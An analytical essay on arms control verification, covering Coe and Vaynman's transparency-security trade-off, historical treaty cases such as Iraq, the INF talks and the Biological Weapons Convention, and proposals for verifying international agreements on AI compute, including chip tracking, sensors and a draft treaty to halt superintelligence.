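Now suppose A's satellites alone give it a 0.1 chance of detecting cheating, and each further 0.1 that inspectors add shifts 0.2 of the conflict payoff from B to A. Any chance of detection between about 0.38 and 0.65 will support a deal. (The minimum is above 0.31 because a stronger A leaves less for B, which makes B harder to deter.) But if each 0.1 shifts 0.6, B can safely allow a chance of detection of only about 0.28. That is too low to deter B from cheating, so no level of access works for both sides, even though both would prefer a deal to none.

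The trade-off is worse when an activity takes more intrusive inspection to detect, and when the inspected sites hold more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors can check for production at a small number of large plants. Turning the material into weapons involves small, quick work that could go on at many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives testing.

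The same argument has been used to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal gave inspectors thorough access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, because visits there could have helped the United States choose targets. Critics who wanted perfect transparency may have been asking for a deal that Iran could not safely accept.

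### The palaces in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991, and inspectors learned of other concealed work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel. Because Iraq was known to be good at hiding weapons work, American analysts were not surprised to find little direct evidence of the programmes and presumed that they continued.

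Only very intrusive inspection could have settled whether Saddam was hiding weapons, and it would have put him in danger. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's security. Senior American officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he had weapons to hide.

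This account explains very well where Iraq obstructed inspectors, since almost all the incidents involved palaces and security sites. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That claim is harder to accept, because other historians and political scientists describe obstacles that would have remained even if inspections had posed no threat to Iraq's security.

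*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on the same period, attributes the main difficulty to Washington, because Iraq's leaders did not believe the United States would ever lift sanctions, whatever Iraq revealed. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes leaders who expected no relief whether they confessed or denied, and who also had trouble controlling their own officials.

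Whether inspections could have prevented the war also depends on why the United States invaded. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that it invaded mainly to prevent a suspected Iraqi nuclear weapon. If so, convincing inspections might have prevented the war. But *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) describes a second school of scholars, who think the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. If they are right, a clean inspection report would have done much less to change that motive.

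Coe and Vaynman also point out that American investigators established the truth after the invasion, at modest cost. But the investigators were working in an occupied country, so their success is weak evidence about what a sitting government could have allowed.

### Warships, silos and missile plants

The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, which limited the tonnage and guns of large warships, are the clearest example of a deal with no provision for inspection. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty thought that on their number and guns "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty expected to notice a large one. The treaties restrained spending on big warships for over a decade, though they did not stop competition in other arms or prevent another world war.

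The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. Inspection could have helped, and the Allies' supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked fairly well. But Britain objected to inspectors at home because they would have revealed that its military stores were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". He was worried about France as well as Germany, because Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack and the French would stop relying on that promise if they learned of the shortage.

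In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at current levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. Eight years later the two governments signed the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, with no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. They add that the negotiators limited silos and submarines because satellites could reliably count those but not the missiles themselves.

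Vaynman also co-wrote a competing explanation. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear missiles, so a satellite photograph of a launch pad did not show which it was for. By 1971 the space rockets were larger and still flew from well-known pads, while the missiles sat in hardened silos. American intelligence could then easily tell the two apart, and Vaynman and Volpe say improved satellites had little to do with it.

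Both changes probably helped, and a third may have mattered as much. In 1964 a freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons, which by itself was a good reason to refuse. Because so much changed between the two negotiations, comparing them cannot establish that monitoring decided the outcome.

The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles are better evidence. These missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to check a deal. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused. As the idea became a real possibility, Americans began to worry that Soviet inspectors would see their stealth aircraft and radars. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory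 to inspection. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, engineers found a way to check missiles while learning less about them. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. The Americans designed an X-ray sensor for the plant's exit that could measure the second stage through the missile's container without recording other details. Both governments found this acceptable, although the United States knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

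By August 1986, Soviet leaders had decided that inspections were less dangerous than they had previously thought. At a Politburo meeting on conventional forces that month, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would find weak and disorganised divisions and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military more than they would weaken the country.

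The sensor made inspection safer, but Soviet divisions were as disorganised in 1986 as they had been in 1983, and it was their leaders' view of the risk that had changed. Leaders who want a treaty may consider an inspection harmless even though their predecessors found it intolerable. This makes it hard to measure how severe the trade-off is separately from how much leaders want a deal.

### Letting out the answer and keeping the secret

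The X-ray sensor worked because it revealed the fact needed to check the treaty and almost nothing else. Daley calls this property filterability and wants negotiators to design for it. An inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what a monitoring device collected and what the other side kept, so that it doesn't have to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. Even with the X-ray sensor, the Soviet side later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

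A neutral organisation could do the same job by inspecting everything and telling the other parties only whether the state had complied. This would remove the trade-off, but only if both sides believed that the organisation was impartial and had not been infiltrated. The UN teams in Iraq did not meet the second condition.

Coe and Vaynman also expect better satellites and sensors to help, since a state that can see enough from outside does not need to be let in. Vaynman is more cautious in the later *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), arguing that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. A rival can use the same tools to extract more secrets from whatever access a state grants. Daley adds that a state must consider what a rival might work out years later by running better software on records it has kept.

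### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves open which technologies will have a severe trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe try to predict this from two features.

The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use. Inspectors need more access when the two are harder to tell apart. The difficulty depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

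The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated, and inspecting them reveals more because they are made and used alongside so many other things. A visit to a drone factory to look for armed drones could also reveal the design of other military drones, the country's capacity to build more in wartime, and commercial secrets about batteries.

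Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 weapons technologies. Because some of these changed over time, they studied 29 episodes, which fall into four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish from civilian versions** | Few obstacles to a deal (2 episodes): long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Secrets are the main obstacle, but manageable (16 episodes): warships, aircraft, artillery |
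| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection is the main obstacle, but sometimes surmountable (6 episodes): nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone" (5 episodes): cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows how a deal can survive when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But nuclear plants are expensive and mostly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its reactors. It did not raise wider military risks, and it saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that it was not building a bomb.

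With widely used but recognisable weapons, states have limited access instead. In eight of the 16 episodes, they agreed on arms limits without any cooperative monitoring. In others, they restricted inspectors to named ports or zones, or set a date for inspections to end.

In the dead zone both problems are severe, and restricting access makes detection worse. The main example is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons in three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. By then satellites also supported ordinary military operations and commercial shipping, so opening them to inspectors would have revealed a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the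 dead zone too. For such technologies they suggest rules about observable behaviour instead of possession, but accept that a violation would then be discovered only after the damage.

### Weak points in the two studies

The anti-satellite case also shows a problem with the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe rely partly on a 1984 report in which the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify. SIPRI's account gives reason to suspect this was partly a pretext. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse. If governments use verification as an excuse, their documents will overstate how often it was the real obstacle.

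Case selection is a further problem, particularly for Coe and Vaynman. They chose three settings that differ in period, weapons and countries, which is a sensible way to test whether a theory holds in different conditions, but nobody could use these cases to estimate how often the trade-off prevents a deal. They note that the arms races in these settings make up almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

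Vaynman and Volpe avoid this by covering every technology that meets their definition, but their results depend partly on that definition. It includes weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but leaves out components, support systems, factories and anything that merely improves other weapons. They say that most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and made their theory look stronger, but that states had little reason to limit them. The exclusion is fair, though it leaves just five episodes in the dead zone and two in the most favourable group. One of the five, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it has no working verification, but a reader asking whether unverified treaties are worth having cannot assume that such a treaty is a failure.

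The model simplifies by assuming that A may miss cheating but never accuses B falsely, and that both sides see the same signal. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would not change their results, although frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, however, the two governments never agreed on what had happened.

Most importantly, the model has only two states, which are rivals. An extension in the appendix lets both arm and inspect each other, but does not add a third state. With many parties, each inspection may reveal secrets to several rivals at once, and some members may not care enough about a violation to punish it, as Roberts found with North Korea and Iraq. Daley uses a two-state example for AI but calls it a simplification, because chips and cloud services are spread across other countries whose cooperation a real agreement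 would need.

The assumption of rivalry matters even more for the verifiability precondition. G measures what a state gains at another's expense by secretly breaking its promise. That gain can be enormous if the state is hiding a missile force. But other governments may lose very little when a state breaks a promise about how it treats its own citizens, and the model gives no reason to think they would need inspectors to make such a promise worthwhile.

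## What can be checked about AI

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements assume the parties are rivals, usually the United States and China, and most start with chips. Developing an advanced model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computation. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a small drive, but computation needs physical machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that tracking electricity, stored data or algorithms would be more intrusive than tracking chips, because electricity has too many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

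AI chips are also scarce, because few companies can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the American company NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, which would make the existing one less of a bottleneck.

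Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Many researchers measure them in H100s, a unit named after an NVIDIA chip. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. However, a missing chip is hard to find again because it looks like any other computer from a distance.

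### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues start from a declaration, in which a government lists its large clusters of chips and what they did. On its own this is self-reporting, which the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short science brief, treats as no replacement for outside oversight. The other parties then need to establish four things:

- that the declared work happened as described
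- that it followed the rules, for example that a model passed a required test
- that the declared chips did no other large jobs
- that no large clusters exist outside the declaration

A cheat will choose whichever of these four is hardest to check. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a breach in each of three but only a 30 percent chance in the fourth, their overall chance of catching the cheat is about 30 percent.

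Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four points.

| Layer | What it observes | What else it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and models a chip processes | Almost anything on the chip, if the security fails | Some features exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
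| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Parts of models and users' data | Needs research, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, with re-running of declared work | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Models and data, when others re-run the work | Several technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Trade and state secrets | Could start soon, but reliability is unclear |
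| Interviews | What employees say or let slip | Trade and state secrets | Could start soon, but reliability is unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Whatever agencies can collect | Already in use |

The security features would make chips record evidence of their own activity. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which can then sign a record of each job. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

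Features built into chips offer the fullest view of what the chips are doing, but a government would have to trust hardware that its rival controls and may have designed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own versions of these features and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, so a serious flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

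Taps and sensors avoid some of this because engineers can build them separately, keep them simple and let both sides examine them. A tap would record a random sample of traffic, since recording all of it could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Sensors would help inspectors estimate the total work the chips did and compare it with the total declared.

Trusted computers could check the declarations by re-running random pieces of the declared work. If 5 percent of the pieces are false, re-running 60 pieces would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance is about 6 percent. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing large deceptions than small ones. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a false piece, which researchers have not yet found a way to guarantee.

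The layers of verification that depend on people need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and a secret project of that size would include many people who could reveal it. But a government can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the team can shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. This seems overstated, because good counter-intelligence could weaken whistleblowing, interviews and foreign espionage at once. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that personnel-based checks could support an agreement alone, but see them as a useful parallel source of evidence that governments could set up fairly quickly.

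### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues judged several kinds of agreement as things stood when they wrote, and again assuming five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
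| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The paper makes assumptions that make verification harder: that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that treaties might have to cover secret military and intelligence uses. Its conclusion that data centres can be checked is therefore more encouraging than it would be under easier assumptions, but it depends on governments paying for the work and letting the equipment in.

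Their preferred design uses a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. When chips in an ordinary data centre run a job, the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code derived from the job's data that does not reveal the data itself. The inspected state later brings the data to the neutral centre, where computers check that it matches the code, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Like the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile plant, this would let inspectors check compliance with the treaty while keeping most other information private.

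Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. They expect new features inside chips to take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace a large share of the chips in use. Scher and Thiergart give similar estimates. They think a register of chip owners and locations is feasible in under a year, and chips that report their location are feasible in two to four years. They estimate that a secure processor fitted beside existing chips would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and install.

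Building a device may take several months, but covering a country's data centres would probably take longer. Baker and colleagues point out that precise monitoring could need millions of taps or sensors, one for every chip. Harack and colleagues say that much is unknown about the cost and difficulty of a large network-based system.

There are fewer estimates of financial cost. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, a rough indication of the expense if existing chips proved too insecure. By comparison, funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading family of monitoring hardware, and announced a further $2–10 million for such mechanisms in 2025.

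### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. It sets four thresholds:

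- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The thresholds for cluster size and training compute are consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10²² operations but about two years to do 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster could do little harm quickly. The thresholds are also very low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴.

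The articles that restrict AI work need different kinds of evidence.

| Article | Main requirement | What checking it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Keep training within the limits and use only approved techniques | Chip tracking for the limits, judgment for the techniques |
| V | Declare all clusters above the threshold and gather them in monitored sites within 120 days | Chip tracking |
| VI | Follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site | Chip tracking |
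| VII | Let inspectors monitor what the chips do | Chip tracking, with sensors, cameras and re-running of work |
| VIII | Stop research that materially advances superintelligence or undermines verification | Judgments about research |
| IX | Interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations | Judgments about research |

Even the chip clauses are harder to check at these levels than at a higher cap. Suppose sensors at a site with 10,000 chips leave 5 percent of the work unexplained. That is the output of 500 chips, or roughly 5 × 10²³ operations a month at the rate used earlier for the 10²⁶ cap. Those chips would take 16 years to reach 10²⁶ operations but only two months to reach 10²⁴, so sensors that are good enough for a treaty with the higher cap may be useless for one with the lower cap. The draft would therefore put inspectors on site and require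 chips to be switched off where nobody can verify their use.

The research clauses are even harder to check. Article VIII allows work on medical diagnosis, for example, if it doesn't advance general abilities. But a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train a diagnostic model may have found a cheaper way to train any model. A technical body would decide whether such work was allowed and could change the boundary later, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent.

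Instruments can't check compliance with the ban on research, but Scher and colleagues cannot simply drop it, because the limits on computation that instruments can check depend on it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a run of less than 4 × 10²² operations could match one that had needed 10²⁴. Unless the ban slowed this improvement, the limits would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary computers.

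A ban on this research is easier to verify because few people do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and they expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects. They acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware could work on alternative methods, and they call verifying the ban "a complex and sensitive undertaking".

### When better monitoring looks like better spying

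An AI data centre holds much that a government would not want a rival to see, including valuable models, customers' data and possibly military work. Mark Daley describes a feedback loop that can worsen this transparency-security trade-off, in which better monitoring raises fears of spying. A meter that shows only whether chips are switched on reveals little. Distinguishing a training run from ordinary customer use requires more detailed readings, which may also reveal how a rival's model works. The inspected government then has reason to restrict the equipment, so the other side gets less evidence and has reason to ask for even better equipment.

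The neutral data centre is meant to escape this loop by improving the analysis without sending more information to the rival. It would shift some of the mistrust to the equipment, since each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden something in it.

AI as a whole falls in the dead zone on Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions: its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and both the economy and the armed forces use it widely. The same chips, for example, can run a military model or a shopping assistant. Large training runs are a more promising target for verification because they happen in fewer places.

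Governments could also change where these runs fall on the two dimensions. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that a visit reveals less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections to the outside. Developers could still use such a group to answer text questions, but could not efficiently combine it with others for a large training run. This would make permitted and forbidden uses easier to tell apart.

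If both measures worked, large training runs would look more like nuclear technology, which inspectors can check at a limited number of sites. That is plausible for a company's training cluster, less plausible for a data centre that also serves an army, and least plausible for AI in weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect little improvement.

### The state of the work in 2026

Scher and colleagues concentrated on training partly because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to create superintelligence themselves. Within a year, people at AI companies were worried about AI doing AI research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to a report from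 IFP, an American think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies backed that month's call. The report recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Checking how companies run their models is harder than checking whether they are training new ones, because forbidden research and permitted customer service can use the same model on the same chips. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, gives examples of narrower claims a company might prove. One is that certain chips are running models, not training them. Another is that the model a company uses for its own research is the one that passed certain tests. Proving either would not show what the model was working on.

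Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running the work on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is the kind of adversarial testing Daley wanted before negotiators commit. But these descriptions come from Amodo, which has an interest in the field, and the projects cover only a few racks, far less than a national network of data centres.

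Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that others can check. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements the US and China both accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

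Chinese interest extends to proof as well as oversight. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography can then prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing the model or its data. This gives researchers in the two countries a shared technical language, but it does not mean that either government has agreed to let in the other's equipment.

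### Choosing a number to limit

Counting operations is a crude way to measure danger because better algorithms get more from the same computation. A treaty could instead set a limit on a model's perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

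perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*]

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive for verification because it is a single number, a neutral data centre could calculate it without releasing the model, and it would reflect some improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. The parties would still have to agree on the test text and how to divide it, and keep it out of the training data.

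But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For instance, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, can make it much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text.

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. A developer could spread a model's probabilities more evenly, which would worsen the model's score without changing which piece it ranked first. Rivals under a treaty would each have a reason to do this, because it would keep their measured scores within the limit while their models became more capable. Testing abilities directly would measure the danger more closely, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work calls evaluating frontier models a difficult problem. Operation counts are easier to check than perplexity or abilities, which justifies using them to trigger closer examination but not treating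 them as a measure of safety.

### Properties out of reach

Some properties of AI would remain largely beyond these methods even if the chips, sensors and inspectors all worked as planned:

- the social effects of permitted use, such as whether officials stop questioning an AI system's recommendations
- who gains or loses income and power when companies use AI lawfully
- training and use on a small scale, which Baker and colleagues mostly leave outside their scheme
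- what people do on their own computers with models that anyone can already download
- dangerous abilities that existing tests fail to find
- the detailed behaviour of mobile devices such as armed drones
- new algorithms that a few people can develop with ordinary hardware
- whether a model that meets every technical rule is actually safe

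## Limits agreed without any way to check them

A negotiator who accepted the verifiability precondition would leave properties like these out of any AI agreement, reasoning that an unchecked limit is worse than none. Governments have tried unchecked limits on weapons several times, and the results only partly support this false-security premise.

### A ban that followed disarmament

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile use. Governments signed it in April 1972 and it took effect in March 1975. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia now has one.

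The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections partly because the Soviet Union would have refused them. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, writes that Moscow would not consider on-site verification until 1986. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons unconditionally in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. He had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and his advisers thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be much use in war. Negotiators had also begun to treat biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. A chemical weapons treaty with inspections took another two decades.

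So the United States gave up few weapons, if any, under the treaty. In terms of the earlier payoff example, its loss from complying while a rival cheated was small.

### What the Soviet Union did next

Leitenberg found that the Soviet Union set up most of its illegal institutes and laboratories after the treaty, when the United States had dismantled its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. From 1984 the United States used its annual compliance reports to accuse the Soviet Union of violations. In 1986 the Soviet ambassador told a review conference that his country had no biological weapons and did no research to produce them.

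The parties also agreed at that conference to exchange information about their laboratories. In 1987 the Soviet Union listed five under its defence ministry. In 1989 a later Soviet submission and Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain, revealed a second network run by nominally civilian agencies. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied everything. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to "a lag in implementing" the treaty.

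Yeltsin banned the work that April, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Two more defectors gave Western governments reason to think some of the work continued. By May 1996 Russia had still not let Western visitors into its military laboratories. Leitenberg credits what progress there was to heavy British and American pressure, backed by an American law that withheld money for dismantling Russian weapons unless the president certified that Russia was committed to keeping its arms control agreements.

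This is strong evidence for the detection premise. The Soviet Union ran a huge illegal programme for well over a decade, and other governments got firm evidence of it only because an insider defected. But American intelligence had been nearly as ignorant before the treaty. A 1963 estimate assumed that the Soviet Union was researching biological weapons but identified no factory for mass-producing them.

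The false-security premise has less support. By 1984 the US government officially believed that the Soviet Union was cheating. It could have left the treaty on three months' notice and rebuilt its arsenal, but it did neither. It apparently thought it would gain little by leaving, even though it had more reason to complain than any other government.

A treaty without checks can also do harm by making people careless, which is a more persuasive argument for requiring verification. Leitenberg recalls that arms control specialists largely assumed after 1972 that biological warfare was finished. A country that believes this may spend less on vaccines and on detecting outbreaks. The lack of checks also left Soviet scientists guessing whether the United States was complying. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the civilian network who emigrated in 1992, later said he had believed for years that the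 Americans were cheating too. Inspections in the United States might have removed one of the Soviet programme's justifications, though perhaps not its political support.

### Twenty-one measures and a thousand brackets

In 1991, after the Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, the parties asked government experts to study ways of verifying the treaty. The group, known as VEREX, examined 21 measures. Some, such as reading scientific publications or using satellites, needed no access to sites. Others, such as interviews, sampling and permanent monitors, would require access to laboratories and factories. The experts assessed how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would put commercial secrets at risk.

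They reported in 1993 that combinations of the measures would strengthen the treaty, but admitted there were technical gaps. According to Revill, Borrie and Lennane's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022), negotiators then met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 to draft a binding protocol. Their last working text had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, then wrote a compromise version.

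Under Tóth's text, each state would declare the sites that would be most useful for making biological weapons. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and could make further visits to clear up questions about a declaration. A state that suspected a serious violation could ask for a challenge investigation, including at an undeclared site.

The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001 and the negotiations collapsed. Rosenberg, who had defended the protocol shortly before the rejection, lists three American objections: it was too weak, endangered military and commercial secrets, and would undermine export controls. An internal review had reportedly found 38 problems.

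Rosenberg thought the complaint that the protocol was weak was disingenuous, because American negotiators had asked for many of the weak provisions. They had obtained exemptions for biodefence laboratories, a ban on taking samples during ordinary visits, and host government control over what visitors could see. But Revill and colleagues say other major powers shared some of the United States' doubts, and that most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" for the protocol before it failed.

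### Catching cheats or getting in their way

The US government applied its usual standard of verifiability and asked whether the protocol would catch cheats, while the protocol's defenders asked whether it would make cheating harder.

The protocol clearly failed the first test. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also grow a weapon, and a careful host can clean a room before visitors arrive. Rosenberg agreed, but replied that the protocol was not designed to meet that standard. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, had told Congress much the same in September 2000, saying that the United States was seeking openness that could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat".

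Rosenberg takes her main example of how this would work from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. A government that wants biological weapons would prefer to hide the work in a commercial plant, which gives it an excuse to buy equipment and hire staff. If it had to declare the plant, and inspectors might visit, it would probably move the work to a secret site. That would cost more and create new risks, because the government would have no innocent explanation if somebody found an undeclared site.

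Under Coe and Vaynman's inequality, such an obstacle can matter even if detection stays poor, because a deal needs a lower chance of detection when arming costs the cheat more. In the first row of the earlier table, arming cost the cheat 0.1 per period and a deal needed about a 31 percent chance of detection. If the need to hide raised that cost to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the deal would need only about an 18 percent chance.

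How much harder cheating would become depends on the cheat. A small state that hoped to make weapons in a vaccine factory might give up. The Soviet Union had already paid for a large secret network, so adding more concealment would probably have made little difference. When the United States rejected the protocol, it argued that the text would fail to catch a determined government and do little to deter one. A weak visit might even help a cheat, who could point to the inspectors' favourable report.

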